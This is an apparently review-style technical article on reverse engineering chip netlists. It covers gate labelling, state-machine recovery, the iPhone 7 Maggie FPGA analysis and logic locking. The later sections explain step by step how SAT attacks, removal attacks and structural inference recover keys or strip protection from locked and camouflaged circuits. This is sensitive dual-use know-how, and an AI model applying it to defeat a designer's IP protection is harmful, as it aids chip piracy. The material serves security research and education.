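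The later paper's coverage range of 45% to 93% comes from a revised set of algorithms. One added step chooses among overlapping components so that each gate belongs to at most one, which slightly reduces coverage. The revisions greatly changed some counts, such as the number of adders or subtractors reported in the floating-point unit, which fell from 129 in the earlier paper to 37 in the later one. Coverage is a rough measure of success because two descriptions with similar coverage can divide the same circuit into very different parts.

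### Labelling gates with neural networks

Functional matching must first find candidate blocks and then check each one, which takes time. *GNN-RE* (Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) instead trained a graph neural network to label each gate with the type of module it belongs to, such as an adder, multiplier or comparator. The boundaries between modules then follow from the labels. *Wrong Code, Right Structure* (2026), which still uses GNN-RE as its main network, explains how to obtain correct labels for training. The synthesis program keeps the module boundaries at first, so that each gate has a known source, and removes them after recording the labels.

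The network starts with a list of numbers for each gate. They describe its connections to the chip's inputs and outputs, how many wires enter and leave it, and how many gates of each type are nearby. It then updates the list in rounds. In one version that Alrahis and colleagues studied, the rule is

h<sub>v</sub><sup>(l)</sup> = ReLU([W<sub>l</sub> · m<sub>v</sub><sup>(l−1)</sup>, B<sub>l</sub> · h<sub>v</sub><sup>(l−1)</sup>])

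where h<sub>v</sub><sup>(l)</sup> is the list for gate v after round l, and m<sub>v</sub> is the average of its neighbours' lists. W<sub>l</sub> and B<sub>l</sub> are tables of trained weights, the square brackets join two lists into one, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each round brings in information from one step further away. A final layer turns the list into a score for each type of module.

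Alrahis and colleagues report that GNN-RE labelled 98.82% of gates correctly on average, across held-out parts of their own dataset and three public sets of benchmark circuits. *Embracing Graph Neural Networks for Hardware Security* (2022), an overview of the field, gives a more cautious figure of over 80%. The circuits were small. *AppGNN* (2022), which reused some of the data, lists 51,472 gates in 19 circuits for the largest collection, an average of about 2,700. Karadağ and colleagues could not reproduce GNN-RE's key results. They also report that the test netlists were unoptimised, with no logic merged across module boundaries. The 98.82% is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a commercial chip, where synthesis usually merges logic across these boundaries.

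The labels are also sensitive to changes that leave the function intact. Zhao and Shamsi generated random circuits from six operations and rewrote some of the gates, for example by replacing an AND gate with a NOR gate and two inverters. This greatly reduced the accuracy of a network like GNN-RE. Adding information about what the gates compute or training on rewritten circuits recovered some of the loss. In *AppGNN*, average accuracy fell from 98% to 53% on approximate circuits, which save power or area by allowing small errors in the result. Rewriting the gates would not affect an equivalence check. The check would correctly reject an approximate adder, but that wouldn't be very helpful to someone who wants to know what the circuit is for.

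A neural network's label can still be useful as a guess that an exact method then checks. Gamora, a 2023 program by Wu, Li and colleagues, uses a graph neural network to find adders in large netlists. *ReVEAL* (2025) describes Gamora as a tool for identifying small building blocks. It trains a network to infer higher-level design choices in optimised multipliers, and uses those predictions to guide a formal verification program, which can catch a wrong prediction.

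### Searching through equivalent circuits

BoolE, from 2025, finds adders with equality saturation, which involves no statistical guessing. This method rewrites an expression but keeps the original, and uses a data structure called an e-graph to record that the two are equal. If the netlist contains (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b)), BoolE can apply rules of Boolean algebra until the e-graph also contains the first carry circuit listed above, which it recognises as a majority function. The order of the rules matters less than in ordinary rewriting, which discards the original and so can remove a form that a later step needs.

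Every rule preserves the function, so an adder found in this way is certain to be one. Failing to find an adder proves nothing, since the e-graph can grow too large for the program to finish. Karadağ and colleagues place this technique and Gamora's among those that restore adders to a netlist to make later equivalence checks easier. The reason is visible in the full adder. If the bits are treated as ordinary numbers, a XOR b becomes a + b − 2ab, and a chain of such gates produces a rapidly growing number of products. The complete full adder obeys a much simpler equation:

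a + b + c = sum + 2 × carry

A program given the locations of the adders can use this equation to avoid most of the products. This helps with multipliers, which contain many adders and are difficult for SAT solvers.

### HAWKEYE: finding ciphers by their shape

An analyst looking for a secret cipher has no copy of it to put in a library, so HAWKEYE, the program by Leander and colleagues, relies on features that most ciphers share. A cipher stores its working data in a state register and repeatedly passes it through the same scrambling logic. The state should affect only itself and the encrypted output, which keeps the data secret, and each bit of the state should soon affect all the others, so that the data is well scrambled.

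HAWKEYE starts from each flip-flop and finds the flip-flops that its value can reach after one clock tick, two ticks and so on, up to ten. If the number of flip-flops stops growing, the set may be a state register. For one bit of the AES cipher's 128-bit state, the numbers are 32, 128 and 128. HAWKEYE discards sets of fewer than 40 flip-flops. It also has to avoid following the data out through the register that holds the encrypted output. One method follows only flip-flops with the same control signals, and another keeps only flip-flops that can all affect one another.

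For some ciphers, HAWKEYE can then identify the S-boxes, small tables that replace one group of bits with another. It computes each S-box's complete table and compares it with a database of known S-boxes. The comparison ignores the order of the inputs and outputs, along with certain other simple changes, which avoids the input-order problem. As a result, HAWKEYE cannot distinguish S-boxes that differ only in those ways.

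Leander and colleagues tested HAWKEYE on a version of the OpenTitan chip with 424,341 gates. The search took 44.3 seconds and produced 25 candidates, of which 12 were correct. Six of those 12 were random number generators, which the researchers counted as correct because an analyst could not know in advance whether they served a cryptographic purpose. Adding the second method reduced the list to 21 without losing any of the 12. The false candidates included counters, state machines and error-correcting circuits. In tests on separate ciphers, HAWKEYE found the state or key register in all 18 designs for fixed chips and in 17 of 18 FPGA designs, missing one that kept its S-boxes in memory.

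Karadağ and colleagues reproduced HAWKEYE's key results. Its candidates are still only suggestions, but a person can check 25 candidates far more easily than 424,341 gates. Leander and colleagues say it would be inappropriate to claim theoretical correctness for the search. They did not design it for ciphers with protection against side-channel attacks or for those that compute all their rounds without storing anything in between, and it missed several circuits of the second kind in OpenTitan.

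### The need for a library

All of these methods require someone to decide in advance what to look for. Subramanyan and colleagues could identify the 8051's ALU because they had learned its operations and the size of its inputs from the processor's instruction set. They knew that their largest chip included a video controller, so they wrote an algorithm to find its frame buffer, the memory that holds the image. The algorithm recognised a structure of more than 12,000 gates. They also wrote an algorithm to find population counters, which count the 1s in a word, but none of their test circuits contained one.

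The choice of library affects each method differently. An equivalence check finds no match when the library lacks the operation. GNN-RE can only assign module types from its training data, so it can mislabel gates from other types of circuit. HAWKEYE can find an unpublished cipher, but only if the cipher has the expected structure.

Subramanyan and colleagues' program can collect repeated slices that match nothing in its library and present them as unknown modules of tens or hundreds of gates. An analyst then has to simulate each module and work out what it does.

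## From identified blocks to an account of the whole chip

Suppose an analyst has labelled nearly every gate in one part of a chip. The identified blocks include an 8-bit counter that counts down and a shift register, which moves its bits along one place at a time and outputs the last one. Two flip-flops, s1 and s0, and a few gates around them remain unexplained. The analyst has an inventory of parts but doesn't know what starts the counter, when the register shifts, or what the circuit is for. Similarly, someone can label many features of a neural network without being able to tell how the network combines them into an answer.

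Engineers distinguish the data path, which stores and transforms words, from the control path, which determines what the data path does at each clock tick. The control path usually consists of finite-state machines. *ReIGNN* defines such a machine by sets of states S, inputs I and outputs O, a starting state s<sub>0</sub>, and two functions. The function δ: S × I → S gives the next state, and ω gives the control signals. On a chip, a state register holds the current state, and gates compute both functions.

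### Recovering a state machine

In the example, the gates around the two unexplained flip-flops compute:

```
next s0 = NOT s1 AND NOT s0 AND go
next s1 = s0 OR (s1 AND NOT z)
```

Here `go` is an input to the chip, and `z` is 1 when the counter reaches zero. To recover a state machine, an analyst has to find the flip-flops that hold the state, find the other gates that determine it, and work out the transitions. *Hardware Honeypot* (2023) points out that exact methods can do the last two steps if the analyst knows the state after a reset. Finding the state flip-flops still involves guesswork.

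Programs usually search for feedback by looking for strongly connected components, which are groups of circuit elements where a signal can travel from any member to any other. *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019) presented HAL, an open-source program for analysing netlists. HAL finds these groups with Tarjan's algorithm, a standard graph method. Counters and other data registers can also feed back into themselves, so one method that Pan and colleagues describe discards candidates that don't affect a control signal, such as the select input of a multiplexer.

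HAL then converts the logic into binary decision diagrams, a compact form of Boolean function, and tries every input from every state it reaches. Starting from 00, it would find three states in the example:

| State (s1 s0) | Next state |
|---|---|
| 00 | 01 if `go` is 1, otherwise 00 |
| 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 00 if `z` is 1, otherwise 10 |

This takes 12 evaluations, four for each state, and never reaches state 11. Wallat and colleagues used the method on a design with extra states that hide its normal operation until someone enters a secret sequence of inputs. They could read the sequence from the recovered transitions. But they note the computing time grows quickly with the size of the state register and the complexity of the feedback.

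The feedback loop in the example includes the counter as well as the state register. The counter loads a number in state 01 and counts down in state 10, so its bits depend on s1 and s0, and the state depends on the counter through `z`. All ten flip-flops therefore belong to one strongly connected component, and a program that treats them as a single state register has up to 1,024 states to explore instead of three. The shift register is outside the loop because its contents don't affect the state.

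### Joining control to data

The analyst has to trace the control signals into the data path to learn what happens in each state, because the table of transitions shows only how the circuit moves between states. Suppose that state 01 loads new values into the counter and the shift register, and state 10 makes the counter count down and the register shift. The circuit waits for `go`, loads a word and a number, outputs one bit per tick until the count reaches zero, and then waits again. It is probably a serial transmitter if the output leads to a pin, but it may be feeding a checksum if the output leads to a chain of XOR gates.

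Karadağ and colleagues call recovering such a procedure "algorithmic recovery" and interpreting it in the wider system "sensemaking". They found that few papers explicitly combine control and data, and that sensemaking was "largely unexplored". The only approach to sensemaking in the papers they reviewed was for a domain expert to study the recovered algorithm by hand.

### The chip in the iPhone 7

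In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues carried out all of these steps on a commercial device, a small FPGA in the iPhone 7 that Apple calls Maggie. The team concluded from leaked circuit-board diagrams, the phone's firmware and Apple's patents that the chip controls the Taptic Engine, a vibrating actuator that makes the fixed home button feel as if it clicks. They did not know the algorithm it used.

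The FPGA's configuration file was in firmware that anyone can download, and Apple had not encrypted it because this type of FPGA doesn't support encryption. The team extended an open-source project that documents the format and converted the file into a netlist of 5,046 gates. In the netlist, 36 wires were missing a source or destination, and the team repaired them by hand once they understood the surrounding circuitry. They also split complex lookup tables into simpler gates and removed duplicates, which left 5,496 gates to explain.

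| Part of the netlist | Gates | How the team identified them |
|---|---:|---|
| 118 registers | 1,342 | Automatically |
| 160 multiplexers | 1,217 | Automatically |
| 35 arithmetic structures | 692 | Automatically |
| Other data-path modules | 688 | By hand |
| Control logic | 631 | By hand |
| Not assigned | 926 | |

Programs thus assigned 59% of the gates and people another 24%, but the automatic results depended partly on manual work. The team traced by hand 615 gates, which the paper's totals do not list separately, in five communication interfaces. These interfaces often contain the first or last register of a data path, so the team gave their registers to DANA as known groups to help it find others.

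The team could not use standard methods for recovering state machines, because some had no public program and others could not read FPGA netlists. They searched for feedback loops themselves and found 55 strongly connected components. Of these, 48 had three gates or fewer, and one had more than 5,000. At least 800 of the chip's 1,342 flip-flops must belong to that component, so treating it as one state machine would mean up to 2<sup>800</sup> states. Control and data depended on each other, as in the small example, and several state machines were intertwined. The team looked for control flip-flops by checking which ones fed select and enable inputs, but often could not separate the machines even by hand.

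So they watched the circuit run instead. They built an adapter that sat between Maggie and the phone's circuit board, recorded the signals entering and leaving the chip, and fed the recorded inputs into a simulation of the netlist. They could then see the value on any wire at any clock tick, and had to consider only the states that occurred rather than every possible state. They could also check the netlist against the recorded outputs.

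The simulation showed that four units did almost all the arithmetic. Each could multiply two 16-bit numbers and add the product to a 32-bit total, and a state machine kept changing the units' inputs. The team identified the operation at every step in the sequence and traced its inputs back through multiplexers and registers to their sources. This took many weeks and produced a set of equations, which they turned into a Python program whose outputs matched the recordings.

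The team still needed a signal-processing expert to explain the Python program, but the expert could read it without knowing anything about netlists. The algorithm combines and calibrates two sensor signals, estimates the actuator's position and speed, and then adjusts the drive signal to reduce the difference between the actual and desired movement. The team also recovered the exact coefficients of the filters and the controller.

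### Automating the trace

Klix and colleagues later automated much of the tracing with a form of symbolic execution, which calculates with symbols instead of numbers. Unrestricted symbolic execution soon has too many possible paths to follow, so their version takes the control signals from a simulation and keeps only the data symbolic. Suppose a register R loads A + B when a select signal is 0 and A − C when it is 1. If the signal was 0 at the tick being traced, the program writes R = A + B. It then finds when A and B last changed and repeats the process until it reaches chip inputs, constants or other chosen endpoints. Feedback could make this continue forever, so the program gives registers in loops their own variables. With this tool, recovering Maggie's algorithm took days instead of weeks.

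The match with the recordings is good evidence that the Python program describes what Maggie did while the team was watching, but it is no evidence about functions the phone didn't use during that time. The team also couldn't compare their groups of gates with Apple's design, so they tested their improved methods on an open-source signal filter called a Hilbert transformer. The programs assigned over 95% of its gates to groups, recovered every register correctly and put all the bits in the right order. Without being told what the circuit was, an expert identified it from the recovered Python code and drew a diagram that largely matched the official one.

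That test took a few days, while the iPhone study took months, many of them spent building tools. But the filter had only 1,044 gates and consisted mostly of arithmetic, which suits these methods. In the team's tests on open-source designs, the share of gates without memory that the programs could confirm as arithmetic ranged from 1% in one version of a processor to 91% in one version of the filter. Separating control logic automatically remained an unsolved problem. Simulation avoided it here, but simulation requires a working device or realistic inputs.

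### How people analyse netlists

HAL, which the iPhone team also used, lets an analyst view a netlist as a graph, group gates into modules and run Python scripts on them. It can also log everything its users do. *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (Becker, Wiesen and colleagues, 2020) used these logs to study eight cybersecurity students who had completed a 14-week course and one expert with five years' experience. Each received a flat FPGA netlist of 4,653 components and had to remove a watermark, a hidden pattern that identifies the design's owner. The pattern was stored in lookup-table entries that the circuit could never reach.

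All eight students succeeded, taking between 169 and 398 minutes, with an average of 254. The expert took 162. On average, the students spent 12% of their time finding 50 components that might contain the watermark, 58% working out which 30 did, and 30% removing it. They ran an average of 117 scripts and inspected 123 components by hand. Looking at individual components often gave them the idea for a script, and they did most of the work with scripts.

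Programming skill doesn't seem to explain the difference in speed. Only 47% of the fastest student's scripts had correct syntax, compared with 73% of the slowest student's. The fastest student divided the problem into smaller ones and planned ahead for removing the watermark. Both got stuck on reading data out of the components, the fastest for 10 minutes and the slowest for more than 70. Students with better working memory also tended to finish sooner, but Becker and colleagues had too few participants for a statistical test.

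The study shows how trained people carry out a narrow search. The researchers chose students who had done well in the course and gave them all an error-free netlist and the paper that described the watermarking method. Working out an unknown algorithm, as the iPhone team did, is a much less defined task.

Larger studies have used much simpler circuits. In *I see an IC*, Walendy, Becker and colleagues (2024) tracked the eye movements of 41 people as they solved puzzles with three inputs and two outputs. Some explained their thinking during the task, and others afterwards, while watching a recording of their own gaze. Eye tracking showed which gates people were looking at, and the later explanations were more detailed. The study mainly tested these research methods rather than how well people understand chips. The puzzles came from a program called ReverSim. When experienced analysts tried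 it for *REVERSIM* (2023), some said the puzzles were only partly comparable in complexity to real netlists, which they usually analyse with their own scripts or semi-automated tools.

Experts are hard to recruit because most work for government agencies or a few specialised companies. *CRESS* (2026), which developed a score for how vulnerable hardware is to reverse engineering, relied on 21 interviews, some with its own authors, and could use only 19 for most questions. Fyrbiak and colleagues argue that reverse engineering always succeeds with enough resources, so the important question is how much time and money it takes. These studies are too small or too simple to provide an estimate for a large chip.

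### What the 2026 review found

The review by Karadağ and colleagues covers 87 papers on imaging chips, 23 on FPGAs and 77 on analysing netlists. It found no method that automates the whole process from a netlist to an explanation. Programs for separate steps are often hard to combine because they make incompatible assumptions or need hand-tuned settings. Most work on netlists stops at grouping gates and identifying modules. Even those steps often look easier in tests than they would be in practice, because the methods rely on error-free netlists and sometimes on unoptimised circuits. Some also require the correct module boundaries in advance. The search for papers ended in December 2025, before most of the work with language-model agents, which can now do part of this analysis.

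Karadağ and colleagues also tried to reproduce published results. Only 31 of the 187 papers reported public materials such as programs or data, and because two shared the same materials, there were 30 sets to test. Five sets were no longer accessible and one was incomplete. All 20 of the available tools ran, though 14 needed adjustments. The reviewers could test the results of 18 papers and reproduced the key results of seven.

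Seven papers are 4% of the total, but the methods in the other 96% did not necessarily fail. The reviewers had nothing to run for 156 papers, which reported no public materials. Among the 18 they could test, the success rate was 39%, and most failures occurred because test circuits, correct answers or scoring programs were missing. A missing test circuit leaves a claim unconfirmed but doesn't show that it is false. The reviewers did not contact the creators of the materials because they thought this would not have solved the problems. That is debatable, since a creator might still have had the missing files.

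A successful reproduction is also limited evidence, because it may only repeat a result on the original test circuits. The iPhone study is among the seven, but its authors agreed with Apple and Lattice not to publish Maggie's netlist, so the reproduced results must come from the open-source designs, not from the analysis of the phone. The study also shares several authors with the review, including Klix. But the reviewers could not reproduce the main results of the DANA paper, even though Christof Paar is an author of both that paper and the review.

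The review covers only public research. Of the papers with defence funding or affiliations, 10% released materials, compared with 7% of those with industry affiliations and 19% of the rest. Agencies and companies may have better methods that they don't publish, but outsiders can't check how well those methods work. Karadağ and colleagues note that even a government agency may have to take a contractor's results on trust.

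## Logic locking and the satisfiability attack

Logic locking is one way for designers to make a netlist harder for copiers to use. The designer adds extra inputs, called key inputs, to the circuit before sending it to the factory. The chip works correctly only when these inputs receive a secret key, which the designer loads into protected memory after manufacture. A dishonest factory can still make extra chips, but they give wrong outputs without the key.

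The circuits in the previous sections were hard to interpret mostly because synthesis had discarded information. A locked circuit, by contrast, hides part of its design on purpose. Researchers have been breaking locks and proposing better ones for more than a decade, and their results show how well deliberate concealment works.

### Locks, camouflaged gates and obfuscation

The simplest lock puts an XOR gate on an existing wire and connects the gate's other input to a key bit. If the key bit is 0, the signal passes through unchanged, and if it is 1, the gate inverts the signal. An XNOR gate works the other way round. If F(x) is the original circuit's output for input x, and L(x, k) is the locked circuit's output with key k, then a correct key k* satisfies

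L(x, k*) = F(x) for every input x.

Camouflaging hides what individual gates do from someone looking at the chip through a microscope. *Removal Attacks on Logic Locking and Camouflaging Techniques* (2017), by Yasin, Mazumdar and colleagues, describes a cell that either inverts its input or passes it on unchanged, depending on which of two contacts is a dummy. Both versions look the same from above. The factory has to know which version to make, so camouflaging protects a design only from people who take finished chips apart, whereas locking is meant to protect it from the factory too. The two are almost the same mathematically, because an analyst can replace a camouflaged gate with all the gates it might be, add a multiplexer to choose among them, and treat the multiplexer's select inputs as key bits. Yasin and colleagues therefore use the same algorithms to test both.

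Function-preserving obfuscation changes a netlist's structure but not its behaviour, for example by resynthesising the logic or moving flip-flops. The result may be harder to read, but no information about the circuit's function is missing, so an analyst can still prove that a proposed description is correct. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents*, language-model agents recovered compact, provably equivalent code in 35 of 39 runs on netlists obfuscated in this way.

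Locks and camouflaged gates withhold information. When the same study gave false labels to the cell types in a 43-gate circuit, simulation still left 379 possible ways to match labels to functions. Anyone who has a neural network's weights can compute its output for any input, so in this respect the weights resemble an obfuscated netlist more than a locked one.

### What the attacker has

Most attacks assume the attacker has the locked netlist and an oracle, which is a working chip loaded with the correct key. As *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* (2017) explains, a dishonest factory could have both, because it makes the chips and can buy an unlocked one on the open market. The attacker can apply any input to the working chip and observe the output, but can't read the key, which designers are assumed to keep in memory that resists imaging.

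El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara (2017) point out in *Reverse Engineering Camouflaged Sequential Circuits Without Scan Access* that if a circuit has flip-flops, the standard attack also has to set and read them through the chip's test circuitry. This access lets the attack treat the logic between the flip-flops as a circuit without memory. An attacker without it can give the solver several copies of the logic joined end to end, one for each clock cycle, but each copy makes the problem larger.

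### How the attack works

A 64-bit key has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> possible values. Testing them all at a billion per second would take almost 600 years. Early arguments for locking and camouflaging relied on numbers like this. One early proposal claimed that camouflaging 63 well-chosen gates in a circuit of about 2,400 would keep an attacker busy for thousands of years.

In 2015 two papers showed that an attacker can exclude many possibilities with one query. Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015), in *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, attacked locked circuits, and *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging* (2015) applied the same idea to camouflaged ones. For a locked circuit, the attack proceeds as follows:

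1. Ask a SAT solver for an input x and two keys that agree with all the oracle's replies so far but give different outputs for x.
2. If the solver finds them, apply x to the oracle and record the output.
3. Require every remaining key to reproduce that output, and return to step 1.
4. If the solver proves that no such input exists, ask it for any key that agrees with all the replies.

Researchers call x a distinguishing input because the two keys give different outputs for it. At least one of the two must be wrong, and the working chip's output for x often rules out many other keys too. When the solver can find no more distinguishing inputs, it has proved that all the remaining keys give the same outputs for every possible input, even though the attacker has tested only a few. The correct key is always among the remaining keys, so any of them will unlock the chip.

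Suppose a designer locks the circuit y = (a AND b) OR c with two key bits:

```
y = ((a AND b) XOR k1) OR (c XOR k2)
```

The correct key is 00. The table gives the output of each key for two of the eight possible inputs.

| Key (k1 k2) | Output for a = b = c = 1 | Output for a = b = c = 0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 00 | 1 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Working chip | 1 | 0 |

The attacker starts with all four keys as candidates. The solver might return a = b = c = 1, for which keys 00 and 11 give different outputs. The chip outputs 1, which excludes only key 11, because the other three keys also give 1. The solver then finds that keys 00 and 01 give different outputs for a = b = c = 0. The chip outputs 0, which excludes both 01 and 10. Only 00 is left, and the attack ends after two queries. If the solver had chosen a = b = c = 0 first, one query would have been enough, because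 key 11 also gives the wrong output there.

Subramanyan, Ray and Malik tested six published locking schemes and found all six vulnerable. They recovered keys for 418 of 441 locked circuits, or 95%. When the full attack failed, a related algorithm could sometimes reveal some key bits.

The camouflaging study used five larger circuits with between 2,406 and 19,234 gates, of which 56 to 128 were camouflaged. Each camouflaged gate could be an XOR, NAND or NOR gate, so 63 of them allowed 3<sup>63</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, combinations. Trying them all at a billion per second would take more than 10<sup>13</sup> years. The attack succeeded on every circuit in under 42 minutes. It also worked on a small circuit with all 160 gates camouflaged. Choosing which gates to camouflage by the method meant to force a brute-force search gave no clear advantage over choosing them at random.

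The researchers attributed this success to the small number of inputs needed to rule out every wrong combination. They also proved that the underlying problems are as hard as SAT in the worst case, though these circuits were evidently much easier.

### Making each query less useful

The attack takes as long as all its rounds combined, so a designer can resist it by increasing the number of rounds it needs or by making each solver call slower. SARLock and Anti-SAT, two locks that followed the 2015 attack, increase the number of rounds by ensuring that each query rules out very few keys.

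SARLock compares the circuit's input with the key and inverts the output when they match, unless the key is correct:

L(x, k) = F(x) XOR [x = k and x ≠ k*]

The square brackets equal 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Each wrong key gives a wrong output for exactly one input, and each input exposes at most one wrong key. If the designer applied SARLock to the circuit above with a three-bit key, the attacker would need seven queries, almost the whole truth table, to rule out the seven wrong keys. A 64-bit key would require about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> queries, so SARLock forces the attacker back to the brute-force search that the 2015 attack had avoided.

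Anti-SAT uses two blocks with the same inputs X but separate keys K<sub>1</sub> and K<sub>2</sub>, each n bits long. One block computes a function g and the other computes its inverse. An AND gate joins their outputs:

Y = g(X XOR K<sub>1</sub>) AND NOT g(X XOR K<sub>2</sub>)

The circuit XORs Y into one of its wires, so it works normally whenever Y is 0. If the two keys are equal, the blocks always give opposite outputs and Y stays at 0.

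The minimum number of queries follows from counting keys. There are 2<sup>2n</sup> pairs of keys, of which at most 2<sup>2n</sup> − 2<sup>n</sup> are wrong. Let p be the number of inputs for which g outputs 1. For a given X, p choices of K<sub>1</sub> make the first block output 1, and 2<sup>n</sup> − p choices of K<sub>2</sub> make the second do so. One query can therefore exclude at most p(2<sup>n</sup> − p) pairs, and the attack needs at least

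(2<sup>2n</sup> − 2<sup>n</sup>) / (p(2<sup>n</sup> − p))

queries. If g is an AND of all its inputs, then p = 1 and the minimum is 2<sup>n</sup>. Yasin and colleagues found that the SAT attack took more than a day on a block of this kind with n = 16, for which the minimum is 65,536 queries.

A serious drawback of this protection is that, with p = 1, a wrong key corrupts Y for only one pattern of X. A thief who loads a random 64-bit SARLock key gets a chip that works on practically every input. Designers therefore combined these locks with older ones that cause more errors when the key is wrong. Shen, Rezaei and Zhou, in *SAT‐based Bit‐flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions*, responded with an attack that first separates the two groups of key bits. Another attack, AppSAT, adds random queries to the SAT attack and stops when the remaining errors are very rare. The resulting key is only approximately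 correct, but it defeats the older lock.

### Finding the added block and removing it

An attacker who can find the lock's circuitry in the netlist doesn't need the key at all. Yasin and colleagues found Anti-SAT blocks by calculating how often each wire would be 1 if every chip input and key bit were equally likely to be 0 or 1. They define a wire's skew as

s = Pr[wire = 1] − 0.5

An ordinary input has a skew of 0. An AND of 16 such inputs is 1 in only one of 65,536 cases, so its skew is almost −0.5, and its inverse has a skew of almost +0.5. The gate that joins the two Anti-SAT blocks therefore receives one signal that is nearly always 0 and another that is nearly always 1. Few gates in an ordinary circuit have inputs with such extreme and opposite skews.

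The program calculates the difference in skew at every gate and looks for the largest. It also checks that at least 2n key inputs feed the gate. It then fixes that gate's output at 0 and deletes the logic that served only the lock. This attack requires no oracle, although the attacker may need one afterwards to break an older lock in the rest of the circuit.

The program identified the correct gate in all 17 test circuits, which had between 1,501 and 224,511 gates. The largest took less than an hour and a half. With n = 16, one circuit also contained two ordinary gates with larger differences in skew than the lock's gate, but the check on key inputs excluded them. Raising n to 64 lengthened the key, which made the lock stronger against the SAT attack but also easier to find, because its gate was then the only candidate in every circuit.

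A designer can reduce the skew by choosing a function g that outputs 1 more often, but then each query excludes more keys. For n = 16, the formulas give these results:

| Inputs for which g outputs 1 (p) | Minimum number of queries | Difference in skew |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 65,536 | 0.99997 |
| 256 | 257 | 0.992 |
| 32,768 | 4 | 0 |

Anti-SAT's designers had also proposed adding more key gates and multiplexers to make the lock harder to distinguish from the rest of the circuit. Yasin and colleagues acknowledge that carefully placed key gates defeat their original search, so they developed another attack that starts by running AppSAT. As AppSAT runs, the key bits of the older lock settle on fixed values while many of the Anti-SAT bits keep changing. The attack then looks for a gate where the changing bits meet, with about half coming through each input.

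SARLock was also vulnerable to simple removal. Another scheme camouflaged the inputs of AND trees already in the circuit instead of adding a block. But the inputs to a tree inside a real circuit are rarely random, and Yasin and colleagues used this bias to break the scheme in most of the circuits they tested.

### Removing part of the original function

Stripped-functionality logic locking (SFLL) is meant to make removing the locking circuitry useless. The designer changes the circuit so that it gives wrong outputs for a few secret inputs, and adds a restore unit that corrects them when it has the right key. An attacker who removes the restore unit is left with a faulty circuit.

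Suppose the secret input and the correct key are both 101 in the earlier circuit, y = (a AND b) OR c. The original circuit outputs 1 for this input, so the stripped circuit outputs 0. The restore unit inverts the output whenever the input equals the key. It corrects the error if the key is 101, but if the key is 011, it leaves the error at 101 and adds another at 011. A single query with input 101 would exclude every wrong key, but with a long key the solver is very unlikely to choose the secret input by chance.

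One version, SFLL-HD, changes the output for every input that differs from a k-bit key in exactly h positions. There are "k choose h" such inputs. With the key 101 and h = 1, they are 001, 111 and 100. Changing more outputs makes the stripped circuit less useful to someone who removes the restore unit, but it also makes a query more likely to reach an informative input.

To produce the stripped circuit in SFLL-HD, designers added a comparison circuit with the secret key built in and relied on synthesis to merge this circuit with the surrounding logic. *Special Session*, a 2019 paper by Salmani, Yasin and colleagues, explains that the merging could be incomplete. The FALL attack exploits this weakness by searching the netlist for the comparison circuit's structure and function. It can also break SFLL-Flex, which protects a chosen list of inputs and leaves a similar trace.

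A third version, SFLL-Fault, removes logic from the original circuit instead of adding a comparison circuit. Salmani and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop SFLL, argue that this leaves nothing for FALL to find, and that no attack published by 2019 could break all three versions.

### Reading the key from the structure

Even an ordinary XOR lock can reveal its key through its structure. If a designer inserts an XOR gate wherever the correct key bit is 0 and an XNOR gate wherever it is 1, anyone can read the key from the gate types. Synthesis disguises this by moving and merging inverters, but Salmani and colleagues note that inserting a key gate usually changes only the few levels of logic around it. SAIL, a machine-learning attack, learns which local patterns go with which key values. It works on randomly placed XOR locks but fails on SFLL, where all the key bits enter one restore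 unit and the attacker can't guess them separately.

In another attack, the attacker looks for redundant logic, which could be removed without changing the circuit's outputs. A wrong key bit can create redundant logic that a designer would have no reason to include. The attacker sets one key bit to 0 and then to 1, compares the resulting circuits, and chooses the more plausible value. This attack also needs no oracle, because it relies on an assumption about what sensible designs look like.

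*Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* lists several later attacks that infer keys from circuit structure, including SCOPE (2021), OMLA (2022) and GNNUnlock (2021), which uses a graph neural network against locks described as provably secure. In the study's 2026 tests, a language model guessed the keys of six small XOR locks in 69 of 120 replies, but an attacker would need a working chip or the original design to confirm the guesses.

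Designers have also tried locks that change how the circuit behaves over time. Cyclic locking adds loops that feed the output back into itself under some keys, which disrupts an ordinary SAT attack. The CycSAT attack responds by adding conditions that exclude keys with active loops. Other schemes, such as the one in the design that Wallat and colleagues analysed with HAL, add extra states that the circuit must pass through before it operates normally. Salmani and colleagues consider these schemes vulnerable to programs that reconstruct the state machine or search through a limited number of clock cycles.

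### Formal definitions and their limits

Yasin and colleagues define a lock as secure if the effort needed to find the correct key, "or equivalently" to recover the original function, grows exponentially with the number of key gates. Their own removal attack shows that the two are not equivalent. An attacker who uses queries may need 2<sup>n</sup> of them to find an exact key for Anti-SAT, but an attacker who removes the Anti-SAT block recovers the function without finding any of that block's key bits. A useful definition therefore has to specify the attacker's goal as well as what the attacker has. Someone who wants to understand a design may need only an approximate copy, while someone selling replacement chips may need an exact one.

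A counting argument shows that no lock can cause frequent errors under every wrong key and also hide the function from someone with unlimited computing power and a modest number of queries. Suppose a wrong key gives a wrong output for at least a fraction ε of all inputs. It agrees with the oracle on m random inputs with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. Since an n-bit lock has 2<sup>n</sup> keys, the probability that any key this bad survives is at most

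2<sup>n</sup>(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>.

For a 64-bit key, after 5,800 random queries, the chance that any key wrong on at least 1% of inputs still matches every reply is below one in a million. SARLock withstands this approach only because its wrong keys cause so few errors that they already count as good approximations.

The argument does not cover how long it takes to find a key that agrees with the chip's replies. A lock could still be secure in practice if it made each solver call extremely slow, for example by including logic as complex as a cipher. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a standard form of SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, which weakens the theoretical case for such locks. The 2<sup>n</sup> bound for SARLock and Anti-SAT still holds because it counts queries to the chip, regardless of how quickly the solver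 chooses them.

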